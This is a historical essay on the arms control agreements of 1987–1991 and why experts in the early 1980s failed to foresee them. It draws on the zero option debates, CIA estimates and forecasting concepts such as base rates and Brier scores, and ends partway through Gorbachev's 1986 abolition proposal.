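# Why experts did not foresee the arms control agreements of 1987 to 1991

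## What was agreed between 1987 and 1991, and what foreseeing it would have meant

In the arms control agreements of 1987 to 1991, a group of treaties and announced cuts, the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies gave up a large part of the weapons they had built against each other during the Cold War. Only a few years earlier, arms talks had collapsed. On 23 November 1983, as the first new American missiles reached West Germany, the Soviet delegation in Geneva walked out of the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. The two teams still exchanged farewell gifts, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, but the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, then told reporters that there was no date for another round. The talks on long-range nuclear weapons stopped on 8 December. A week later the Vienna talks on armies in Europe stopped too, after ten years and 31 rounds by the count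 in Time's *East-West* (1983). No East-West arms talks were then in session, as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) noted.

By the end of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all their declared missiles of the kind they had argued about in Geneva. They had signed a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear forces and another, with their allies, to cap the heavy weapons of the armies in Europe. They had also begun to take thousands of battlefield nuclear weapons out of service, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. In the early 1980s, few Western experts had thought cuts on this scale likely.

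### The classes of weapon

Negotiators sorted nuclear weapons mainly by range. Strategic weapons are the intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers that each superpower could use to strike the other's homeland from its own territory or from the sea.

Intermediate-range missiles cover shorter distances. The treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* defines their range as more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 km, and also covers "shorter-range" missiles from 500 to 1,000 km. The Soviet SS-20, which started the dispute, had a range of 5,000 km, carried three warheads and was mobile and easy to hide. NATO, the Western alliance, planned to respond with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, all American and with one warhead each. The term "intermediate" reflected a rather American view of these weapons,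 because from Western Europe they could hit Soviet targets after a very short flight. The Soviet leadership regarded them as the most threatening of all, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents.

Short-range nuclear weapons, also called tactical or battlefield weapons, include nuclear artillery shells, mines, depth bombs and missiles with ranges below 500 km. The "shorter-range" missiles of the INF Treaty are a different class. Conventional forces are the troops, tanks, guns and aircraft that fight without nuclear warheads.

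The classes of weapons were hard to treat separately in practice. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more conventional weapons in Europe than NATO. William Waldegrave, a British minister, told Parliament that it had a lead of roughly three to one in tanks and artillery (Hansard, 1988). Henry Kissinger and other prominent Americans visiting Moscow in February 1987 cited this lead as a reason not to abolish nuclear weapons. A deep cut in one class could therefore look dangerous unless another class also changed.

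### The SALT precedent

In 1983, the main precedent for judging the prospects was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. SALT I ended in May 1972 with two accords. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty severely limited defences against ballistic missiles. In the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, the two sides promised to build no new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement did not cover bombers or limit warheads.

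The lack of a limit on warheads in SALT I mattered a great deal because engineers were learning to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Under SALT I, a hundred missiles with ten warheads each counted the same as a hundred missiles with one each. The United States had developed such warheads by late 1969, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* says that because of this omission, the number of warheads kept growing, which seriously undercut the limits on offensive weapons in both SALT I and SALT II.

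SALT II was somewhat stricter. Its outline of November 1974 allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, and no more than 1,320 systems with multiple warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the finished treaty in June 1979, which would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250. Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. So fourteen years of strategic talks had produced one treaty on missile defences and two signed agreements on offensive weapons. Those two agreements mainly set ceilings under which the number of warheads could keep rising.

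### Three treaties, and two sets of cuts without a treaty

The main terms of what followed are below. The missile counts for the INF Treaty come from the National Security Archive. The figures for 1988 are those the Soviet leader announced to the United Nations in *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988* (Gorbachev, 1988). The remaining terms come from three Arms Control Association fact sheets, *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, *START I at a Glance* and *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

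| Date | Name | Form | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1987 | INF Treaty | US-Soviet treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles; the United States destroyed 677 and 169 |
| 7 December 1988 | Soviet force cuts | Unilateral announcement | 500,000 fewer troops within two years; 10,000 fewer tanks, 8,500 fewer artillery systems and 800 fewer combat aircraft in Eastern Europe and the European Soviet Union |
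| 19 November 1990 | CFE Treaty | Treaty between the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact | For each alliance, at most 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters |
| 31 July 1991 | START | US-Soviet treaty | For each side, at most 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads |
| 27 September and 5 October 1991 | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Reciprocal announcements without a treaty | Both sides to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. The United States to destroy its ground-launched short-range weapons; the Soviet Union to destroy its nuclear artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads |

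The INF Treaty grew out of the zero option, Ronald Reagan's offer of November 1981 to cancel the planned American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty was the first agreement in which the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals, and the first with extensive on-site inspection, in which each side sends inspectors to the other's bases and factories. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the gap in warheads was wider still because each Soviet SS-20 carried three.

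The CFE Treaty was also lopsided. It set the same ceilings for both alliances, but the Warsaw Pact had more weapons and so had to give up more. The Federation of American Scientists counts a little over 20 months of negotiations, a surprisingly short time compared with the ten fruitless years in Vienna. The Soviet cuts of December 1988 were announced before the CFE negotiations began, and the table shows the reductions Moscow promised. In the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), US analysts judged that Moscow had by then withdrawn about half of the forces it had promised to remove from Eastern Europe, and a much smaller share elsewhere. By Waldegrave's figures, even the full cuts would have reduced the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery only from about 3:1 to 2.5:1.

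The size of the cut under START depends on how warheads are counted. The Nuclear Threat Initiative compares the limit of 6,000 warheads with the 10,000 to 12,000 that each side had in 1991, which suggests a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* gives 15 per cent for the United States and 25 per cent for the Soviet Union. Much of the difference probably arises because the limit applied to "accountable" warheads, which could be fewer than the number carried. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. An American bomber could carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles, but each of the first 150 such bombers counted as carrying ten. Fully loaded, those 150 aircraft would have held 3,000 weapons but counted as 1,500 towards the limit. START made real reductions, unlike SALT, but it is an overstatement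 to say that it halved the arsenals.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were the fastest and least formal of the five. George H. W. Bush announced the American measures on television, and Gorbachev replied eight days later. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the combined effect "real disarmament at lightning speed". The pledges were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections, so the results are uncertain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn from service. Nobody in the West could check this figure closely, because estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700.

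### What a forecaster could have been asked

Whether experts "foresaw it" has no clear answer, because "it" covers at least five different events. Someone in early 1984 could have faced any of these questions:

- Will the nuclear talks resume?
- Will the two sides sign any arms treaty?
- Will a treaty cut arsenals deeply, where SALT had only capped them?
- Will Moscow cut its forces alone, or accept larger cuts than the West?
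- Will the Soviet state survive?

Public forecasts about the resumption of talks were fairly good. Reagan told reporters on the morning of the walkout, in an exchange published by the Reagan Library (1983), "I think they'll come back", and declined to say when. Edward Rowny, who led the American START team, said much the same at Harvard some months later, as The Harvard Crimson reported. The Pugwash Newsletter (1984), the bulletin of a movement that brought together scientists from East and West, judged a quick resumption unlikely. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, visited Moscow in May 1984 and afterwards saw no chance of talks resuming before the American elections that November, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984). He was right. The two governments announced new talks on 22 November, about two weeks after the vote, and formal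 negotiations opened in March 1985. Genscher's forecast was more useful than Reagan's and Rowny's because it included a date that anyone could check, while theirs would have been right however long the Soviets took to return.

A forecaster could correctly predict that talks would resume without expecting deep cuts. Deep cuts by treaty required a treaty, and a treaty required talks, so each outcome could be no more likely than the one before it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance that talks would resume, a 50 per cent chance that resumed talks would produce a treaty, and a 20 per cent chance that such a treaty would cut deeply. The chance of deep cuts by treaty would then be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. That reasoning is sensible, and with SALT as the only precedent, 20 per cent for the last step might even have seemed generous.

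Unilateral cuts fall outside this chain because Moscow could announce them without talks or a treaty, as it did in December 1988. A forecaster who considered only negotiations would have missed this way of reducing arsenals.

Whether the Soviet state would survive is easily confused with the other questions, since the union dissolved in December 1991, less than five months after START was signed. The Soviet Union signed all three treaties, and by the time it dissolved, the INF Treaty was four years old and the missiles it covered were gone. For START, the collapse was mostly a complication. Four successor states now held strategic weapons, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1994. The clearest link between the collapse and the agreements is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which Bush began partly out of concern about Moscow's ability to keep control of its arsenal. Still,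 a person could have predicted either the collapse or the agreements without predicting the other. This report is about the agreements, so it addresses the other four questions.

### Terms for judging a forecast

A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. Of five East-West negotiations over the size of forces between 1969 and 1983 (SALT I, SALT II, the intermediate-range talks, the first START talks and the talks in Vienna), two led to a signed agreement, a base rate of 40 per cent, and none led to deep cuts. Because zero out of five does not make deep cuts impossible, a standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The larger difficulty is choosing the comparison, since three of these negotiations had merely stalled, and a different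 class of cases, such as Soviet policy after a change of leader, would give a different number.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them happens. One surprising event therefore cannot show that a low probability was wrong.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the forecasts. A lower score is better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used this kind of measure in his studies of expert political judgment. A sceptic and an optimist might each forecast whether ten unlikely-looking agreements will come about, with the sceptic saying 10 per cent every time and the optimist 40 per cent. If one agreement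 comes about, the sceptic scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on it and the optimist (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, so the optimist looks much wiser. On each of the other nine, the sceptic scores 0.01 and the optimist 0.16. Averaged over all ten, the sceptic scores 0.09 and the optimist 0.18. The sceptic was the better forecaster, and was perfectly calibrated, but anyone who remembers only the agreement that came about will conclude that the optimist was better.

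Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. It distorts memory as well as judgment. An expert who gave the INF Treaty a 10 per cent chance in 1984 may sincerely recall, in 1992, having given it 40. Recollections from after 1991 are therefore weak evidence of what anyone expected, and dated statements written before the event are much stronger evidence.

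## 1979 to 1984: why a far-reaching agreement looked out of reach

The missile dispute grew out of West German worry about the American nuclear guarantee to Europe. In October 1977 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned an audience in London that SALT was making the guarantee less believable. SALT did not cover the new Soviet SS-20 missiles, which could hit most of Western Europe but not the United States. The historian Tim Geiger, in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, describes the resulting fear of "decoupling", that American leaders might not risk their own cities over missiles that could not reach them.

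NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with the double-track decision. The alliance would station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, while the United States would offer Moscow talks on reducing the SS-20s. NATO would deploy fewer missiles if the talks went well.

Alliance politics mattered more than military need in this decision. CIA's *INF Deployment* (1993), an internal history based on more than 20 interviews, records that the Carter administration at first thought its intercontinental missiles could cover any targets in Europe. Carter then needed to repair his reputation for weak leadership in NATO. One interviewee recalled that the military purposes of the missiles "were always sacrificed to politics". This political motive made a bargain harder to imagine, because a government that wants missiles largely to prove that its alliance can deploy them has little reason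 to trade them away before deployment.

Within two weeks of the decision, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter shelved SALT II. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little interest in the second track. According to Boston Review, 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that had led the opposition to Carter's arms control policy, had joined the government by that November, including Reagan himself. Another member, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle, rejected the idea that treaties with Moscow could produce a safer world, telling the press, "I don't agree with any of that."

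The West Europeans still insisted on talks. Reagan committed himself to both tracks in May 1981, after a visit from Schmidt, and negotiations opened in Geneva on 30 November. Hardly anyone in Washington would have started them without NATO's 1979 promise to negotiate.

### The zero option and its sponsors

The idea of a zero option came from Europe. Schmidt's coalition was losing supporters to the peace movement, and he and Genscher hoped a zero option would win some of them back. Through 1981 they pressed it on the Reagan administration and on hesitant NATO partners. When Brezhnev visited Bonn that November, they urged the Soviet side to take it seriously. Their motives were partly domestic, but they seem to have wanted it to succeed, since they would have had little reason to lobby Brezhnev if they had wanted a refusal.

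Other Germans were less hopeful. Leading Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, then in opposition, called the zero option a chimera and accepted it only after Reagan adopted it. Geiger writes that many peace activists also rejected it because they thought Moscow could never accept it and the talks would deadlock at once.

Perle was the zero option's main sponsor in Washington. He expanded it to require the Soviets to scrap their SS-20s in Asia as well as those in Europe, since the missiles were mobile and could be driven west. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, and his aide Richard Burt preferred a trade that would let Moscow keep some SS-20s while NATO deployed enough missiles to match their warheads. Time reported that Perle won after months of infighting, partly because Reagan liked a bold, simple proposal. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Surprising Effect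 of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Haig objected that the zero option was "not negotiable" and would look like a cover for an arms build-up.

Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense and Perle's superior, at first had a different objection. Perle later recalled that Weinberger "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", in which case NATO would never get its missiles. By the National Security Council meeting of 13 October 1981, Weinberger supported the offer. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, he told the meeting that Moscow would "certainly reject" it, and that the United States would come out as "the White Hats" whether the Soviets rejected or accepted it.

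The fullest statement of the case is a paper of 30 October 1981 that Richard Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, circulated to senior officials (Allen 1981, *National Security Planning Group Meeting*). The paper presented a cosmetic deal as a far greater danger than a deadlock. If Moscow offered to cut its 250 SS-20s to 150 on condition that NATO deployed nothing, it argued, parliaments would probably drop the NATO programme and the Soviet advantage would remain. It therefore judged a long stalemate "most conducive to progress on modernization", as long as the public blamed it on a Soviet refusal.

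That passage is strong evidence for the view that Washington designed the zero option to fail. But the same paper contains two arguments that make sense only if its author thought an agreement was possible and worth having. The first is that a total ban would be easier to verify, because a single missile would prove cheating, whereas under a treaty that allowed some missiles, inspectors would also have to find any spares hidden for reloading. The second is that the Soviets would dismantle deployed missiles only "if they genuinely fear we actually will deploy" the American ones. The paper also calls the zero option morally right and, if Moscow agreed to it, militarily right.

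Expectations were lower still inside the government. In the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a briefing memo of 10 November, the head of the agency's arms control staff reported a general consensus among officials that no conceivable agreement on these missiles was both negotiable with Moscow and in the American interest. The talks therefore had two political aims, to keep the allies willing to take the missiles and to convince the public that Soviet stubbornness was preventing an agreement. Perle doubted that even the first could be achieved, because he thought the allies would eventually refuse the missiles.

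The arms control staff favoured a "credible" zero option that left out the SS-12/22, a shorter-range Soviet missile. They warned that including it would make the proposal look unserious to allies and critics, but the 1987 treaty banned that missile too.

Officials later disagreed about whether the zero option was designed to be rejected. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency remembered it as "a formula for stalemate". Wittner quotes Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, who knew at first hand that "some of the people" who designed the proposal expected the Soviets to refuse it, which would let the deployment go ahead. Boston Review lists Reagan, Perle and Weinberger among the officials who denied this intent and instead stressed the need to answer the antinuclear protests in Europe.

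These accounts can be reconciled. Almost everyone expected a refusal. Some officials also wanted one, while others, probably including Reagan, would have welcomed an acceptance. But Reagan's enthusiasm had limits. HuffPost's *Did Reagan Favor Abolishing Nuclear Weapons?* quotes him asking at the meeting of 13 October, "Do we really want a zero-option for the battlefield?" He thought NATO needed its short-range weapons against the larger Soviet armies.

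Margaret Thatcher's recollection of the zero option differs from a record made at the time. The British prime minister later wrote that she had always disliked the proposal and had gone along with it hoping that Moscow would never accept. But *Cold War*, Weinberger's note of his meeting with her on 9 December 1981, records that she was "absolutely delighted" with it. She may have been polite to a visitor, or delighted because she expected a refusal, and the note alone is not enough to tell which.

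Reagan announced the proposal on 18 November 1981. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Nitze the same day that he could not believe the president was serious. Moscow would have had to destroy several hundred missiles it already had, while NATO would only have cancelled planned missiles that West European protesters might well stop without any Soviet concession.

### The walk in the woods

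Nitze, who led the American team in Geneva, regarded the zero option as little more than a good opening position. In July 1982 he tried for a compromise without asking Washington first. He took his Soviet counterpart, Kvitsinsky, for a walk in the woods outside Geneva and showed him four papers. The papers started from the premise that Moscow would not accept zero and ended with fifteen elements of a possible deal.

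Under the deal, NATO would give up the Pershing II, the fast and accurate missile that worried Moscow most, and keep some slower cruise missiles. The Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s sharply. Graham, who served on Nitze's team, recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, that the two sides would have equal numbers of missiles. British and French nuclear forces would not count, although Moscow had always insisted on including them in the Western total.

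Washington's reaction was mixed at first, then hostile. Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, found the ideas intriguing but wrote that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation". Nitze might have ruined the zero option by showing Moscow a deal that allowed some missiles. By Graham's account, the military chiefs at first favoured the compromise, and Reagan was positively inclined. Perle had been out of town, and when he returned he had Weinberger ask for a second meeting, where Reagan turned the deal down. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver".

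Peter Swiers, then at the State Department, had better reasons for refusing than Perle's distaste for compromise. He told the same archive that inspectors could not have checked a limit on mobile missiles because the missiles were easy to hide. He also did not want Washington to abandon the Germans a second time, over a proposal they had backed in public. Carter had earlier persuaded Schmidt to support the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, and had then dropped the plan, leaving Schmidt politically exposed.

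Moscow did not want the deal either, and Graham recalled that neither negotiator mentioned it when the talks resumed. He still thought it would have settled the dispute on terms very favourable to the United States.

The failure was discouraging for anyone forecasting at the time. If the two governments could not accept a partial cut that their own negotiators had drafted, a total ban looked even less likely. That inference is normally sound, because a larger concession is harder to make than a smaller one. Here, though, a ban on the whole class would be easier to verify than a limit, so a government that cared a great deal about cheating could reasonably prefer the larger cut. The paper of 30 October and Swiers both recognized this, but neither took it as a sign that Moscow would agree.

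### What the forecasters got right

By 1983 the two sides' positions were incompatible. In March, Reagan proposed an interim agreement under which both sides would keep equal numbers of warheads, which was close to what Nitze had wanted. But Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, would accept no new American missiles. In December 1982 he had offered to reduce the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles. Time reported that in October 1983 he lowered the proposed limit to about 140, when 243 were in place.

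Both offers closely resembled the one that the paper of 30 October 1981 had warned about, in which the Soviet Union would keep 150 SS-20s and NATO would deploy nothing. In their Special Estimate of October 1982, which the CIA history summarises, the intelligence agencies also predicted that Moscow might offer to dismantle many SS-20 bases if NATO deployed nothing. Andropov made such an offer two months later. The analysts expected NATO to deploy roughly on schedule, and it did.

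This was an improvement on their record. In the Carter years, CIA analysts had doubted that the allies would accept the missiles, and an official on the National Security Council staff "blew his stack" over their pessimism. He was hearing promises directly from West European leaders and suspected the analysts of relying on newspapers. Experts in these years spent much of their effort on whether the missiles would arrive, and gave far less attention to the possibility that both sides would later destroy such missiles.

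CIA's *Andropov's Approach to Key US-Soviet Issues* (1983), a National Intelligence Estimate dated 9 August, gave a fuller set of forecasts for the next two years. The analysts expected Moscow to try to stop the deployment of US missiles in Europe by pressure rather than compromise, and to fail. They thought it would then deploy new weapons of its own but avoid a crisis over Cuba. They expected the war in Afghanistan to continue much as before. In the START talks, they saw Soviet negotiators as insistent on keeping all their heaviest missiles and in no hurry to reach an agreement. Economic problems worried the Soviet leaders, but the analysts did not expect this to affect foreign policy much before 1985.

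Most of this held up well. The clearest error in the Estimate's summary was its failure to foresee the Soviet walkout of November 1983. The Estimate predicted that Moscow would keep negotiating after the deployment and try to trade its newest missiles for NATO's, excluding the SS-20s from the trade.

Reagan's officials made a more hopeful forecast as the Soviets left the talks. They told Time that Moscow might return within a few months, since it could expect better terms from a president campaigning for re-election than from one who had just won. Nitze expected the election to have the opposite effect, and he was right about 1984. On 27 March 1984 he told Reagan and his advisers that an agreement was "not impossible" but that there was a "90% chance you won't" get one, because Moscow would not negotiate seriously in an election year.

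His forecast is one of the few from these years to include a probability, but its accuracy depends heavily on the deadline. If he meant 1984, his 10 per cent chance of an agreement has a Brier score of 0.01, nearly perfect. If he meant no deadline, the INF Treaty raises the score to 0.81. The mention of the election suggests he meant 1984. The Estimate of August 1983 raises the same problem. It looked two years ahead, and the INF Treaty came four years and four months after it, so its analysts could be right about nearly everything in their period and still offer little help in foreseeing the 1987 treaty.

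### Hawks, doves and arms controllers

These forecasts reflected longer-running disagreements about the nature of the Soviet state. Hawks held that the system was hostile by nature and could not reform itself. In *Cold War*, an extract from her memoirs, Thatcher (1993) describes a school of thought, held mainly by historians, that any one person's ability to change a totalitarian system was "almost negligible". Her own view was closer to theirs than to their opponents'. Nitze, who was not a hawk on every question, told a television audience in June 1981 that Moscow might no longer feel deterred from invading Poland or blockading Berlin again, though it did neither.

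The hawkish position contained two conflicting views of what military strength could achieve. One was that Soviet leaders responded only to strength, so enough of it ought eventually to produce concessions. The other was that the Soviet system could not change, so no amount of strength would produce a reliable agreement and the missiles were useful only as weapons. Reagan's public remarks were closer to the first view and Perle's to the second. Both men supported the same missiles and the same zero option, so for several years outsiders had little way of telling the two views apart by looking at policy.

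Doves expected the missiles to make Moscow more hostile and the arms race worse. For this reason, the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980 called on the West German government to withdraw its consent to the deployment, and more than four million West Germans had signed it by 1983. Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s, later described liberals who feared that Reagan was strengthening Kremlin hardliners, and conservatives who thought the Soviet system would keep reproducing itself.

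For about a year the doves' forecast seemed accurate. The American missiles arrived, and the Soviets left the talks and prepared new deployments. Many doves also thought the zero option had no chance of being accepted, and they were right as long as Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko were in charge. They did not foresee that a Soviet leadership would return to the talks and make larger concessions with those missiles already in place.

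The arms controllers, mostly officials and former officials who had worked on SALT or expected something like it, looked for a number both sides could accept. Haig and Burt wanted equal numbers of warheads, and Nitze wanted to balance cruise missiles against a reduced force of SS-20s. As late as March 1984, Nitze suggested that NATO might halt its deployment at 236 warheads if Moscow came down to the same figure in Europe and also made cuts in Asia. These proposals were serious and, by the standards of the time, more realistic than the zero option, but the two sides never signed an agreement to cap intermediate-range missiles at equal numbers. The arms controllers were right that Moscow would refuse zero in 1981, but they overestimated the chances of their own compromises.

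In a long paper for Thatcher in September 1983, the British Foreign Office recommended "balanced and verifiable" agreements at lower levels of spending, and called the Soviet Union "a powerful military Empire in decline". Thatcher ticked the recommendation but put double question marks beside the description of the Soviet Union, according to the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown in *Margaret Thatcher and Perceptions of Change in the Soviet Union*.

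### Those who came close

Reagan has the best claim to have predicted the direction of events. On the day he announced the zero option, he also promised proposals for "genuinely serious reductions" in strategic weapons (extract in Past Daily's *President Reagan and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks*). In the spring of 1983 he wrote in his diary that he and Nitze both believed the Soviets would not move "until & unless we display our Intermediate missiles in Europe". In January 1984, with every negotiation suspended, he declared his support for a zero option for all nuclear arms. After the walkout, some of his officials told Time that deploying the missiles had made an agreement more likely.

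The diary entry is a real forecast, and it correctly predicted that Moscow would accept zero only after the American missiles were in place. That order of events does not show that the missiles caused the change. Like his remark on the day of the walkout that the Soviets would come back, the entry gives no date for what it predicts. He also did not predict what kind of Soviet leader would accept.

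On 8 September 1983 Thatcher invited eight outside specialists to Chequers, her official country house, to discuss the Soviet Union. Brown, one of the eight, wrote the paper on the Soviet political system. He discussed Mikhail Gorbachev as a likely future General Secretary, the party's leader, and called him "the best-educated member of the Politburo and probably the most open-minded". He added that Gorbachev "might well be the most hopeful choice" for Soviet citizens and the outside world. The Foreign Office paper gave the average age of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, as 67 but did not mention Gorbachev.

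Brown's judgment was impressive, but later accounts have made it sound more definite than it was. According to an article in The Independent, he predicted that Gorbachev would soon replace Andropov and would probably differ from all his predecessors. Andropov's immediate successor was in fact Chernenko, and the words Brown quotes from his own paper are more cautious. They concern Gorbachev's mind and education and contain no forecast about missiles.

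Thatcher's recollection needs similar care. She wrote of Gorbachev, "I spotted him because I was searching for someone like him." Brown later obtained her copy of the paper he had written and found that she had underlined none of the points in Gorbachev's favour, although she first raised the idea of inviting Gorbachev to Britain during the discussion. Elsewhere in her memoirs, she admitted that she had not foreseen that autumn how important he would become. After the specialists left, ministers and officials agreed to build up contacts with Moscow slowly. They assumed that the Soviet system would not change fundamentally "in at least the medium term".

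Even so, the seminar led the British government to invite Gorbachev in June 1984 to lead a parliamentary delegation, and he came that December. Thatcher then told Reagan that Gorbachev was "an unusual Russian", less constrained than others and open to debate. Her government only had to think that meeting possible future Soviet leaders was worth a modest effort; it could invite him without thinking radical change likely.

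The CIA and other American agencies also came close in one passage of their August 1983 Estimate, which considered what would follow if Andropov, who was ill, died. They expected no immediate shift in strategy, and there was none when he died in February 1984. In the longer term, however, they thought the next succession "could be a catalyst for a larger reorientation", provided that a significant part of the leadership had come to doubt existing policy. They saw no such pressure yet. The passage was a better account of how Soviet policy might change than anything in the public argument between hawks and doves. But the analysts did not estimate how likely a reorientation was, and they discussed it separately from economic strain, which they expected to have little effect within two years.

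By the end of 1984, someone with access to all these papers could have given a fairly good account of how deep cuts might happen. Deployment would end Moscow's hope of stopping the missiles without making concessions, economic trouble would make the arms race harder to afford, and an open-minded successor might then accept an existing offer. Nobody quoted here combined these steps into one account. Even someone who had done so would have found it hard to give the whole sequence a high probability, because one ailing leader had just succeeded another in Moscow.

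Most experts were less speculative. In February 1985, a month before Gorbachev became General Secretary, Brown attended a conference of British and American foreign policy specialists. The chairman, a retired British ambassador, summed up with the one thing he said they all knew: "The Soviet Union isn't going to change." Brown remembers murmurs of approval.

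## 1985 to 1987: how a proposal expected to fail became the INF Treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev became General Secretary in March 1985, in the same week that the new nuclear talks opened in Geneva. The talks covered strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles and defences in space, the last because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's 1983 programme for defence against ballistic missiles. Both sides had added missiles since the walkout. Staples (1988), in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, an official American history written for the Senate, counts 118 American missiles in Europe by the end of March. The Soviet Union had started building more than ten new SS-20 bases in one year, a record.

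Gorbachev had little experience with nuclear weapons. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in Boston Review that Gorbachev, a party official from a farming region, first dealt with the subject about five years before he took office. He inherited a Politburo that wanted talks but disagreed about their aim. Some members hoped for agreements on the missiles in Europe and on strategic weapons, where a deal looked possible. The General Staff and Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister, cared more about stopping SDI. For nearly two years Gorbachev went back and forth on whether to refuse a deal on missiles without a deal on SDI. Maynard Glitman, who led the American team on intermediate-range missiles, told ADST that Gorbachev dropped this condition in late 1985, restored it in January 1986, dropped it in February and restored it again in October.

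Soviet military thinking had also changed, though little of this was visible from the West. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by the historians Savranskaya and Blanton, traces the change to General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972. Official doctrine assumed that the Warsaw Pact's armies would advance 150 km a day. The studies found that they could not advance even 50 km a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that radiation would kill most of the soldiers. Communist doctrine required every war plan to end in victory, so the planners kept these findings largely to themselves. But the findings gave Soviet generals a purely military reason to want nuclear weapons out of Europe.

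In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva and declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Reagan's adviser on negotiating strategy took this for a major reversal of Soviet policy. But according to Zubok, the Politburo had held this view since the 1970s, and Soviet officials went to Geneva expecting to get no more than this statement from Reagan. After the summit, the talks lost momentum again.

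### A Soviet zero option

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Over five to eight years, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and every nuclear power would scrap its tactical weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would all destroy whatever was left. The plan also required a ban on weapons in space, which would have ended SDI.

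Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff, had started work on the plan the previous spring with a few officers and Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister. They had a draft by mid-summer but held it back until after the Geneva summit, when they thought both leaders might be receptive. General Nikolai Chervov then took it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday by the Black Sea.

Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, compared the drafters to the Americans who had written the zero option in 1981. The Soviet drafters saw almost no chance that the United States would accept, but they expected the offer to help them in the negotiations and in propaganda. According to General Viktor Starodubov, Akhromeyev also reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its lead in conventional weapons. Starodubov called his memoir *From Disarmament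 to Capitulation*, so he may have wanted to make the General Staff look hard-headed. But Dobrynin also admitted that the plan contained elements of propaganda.

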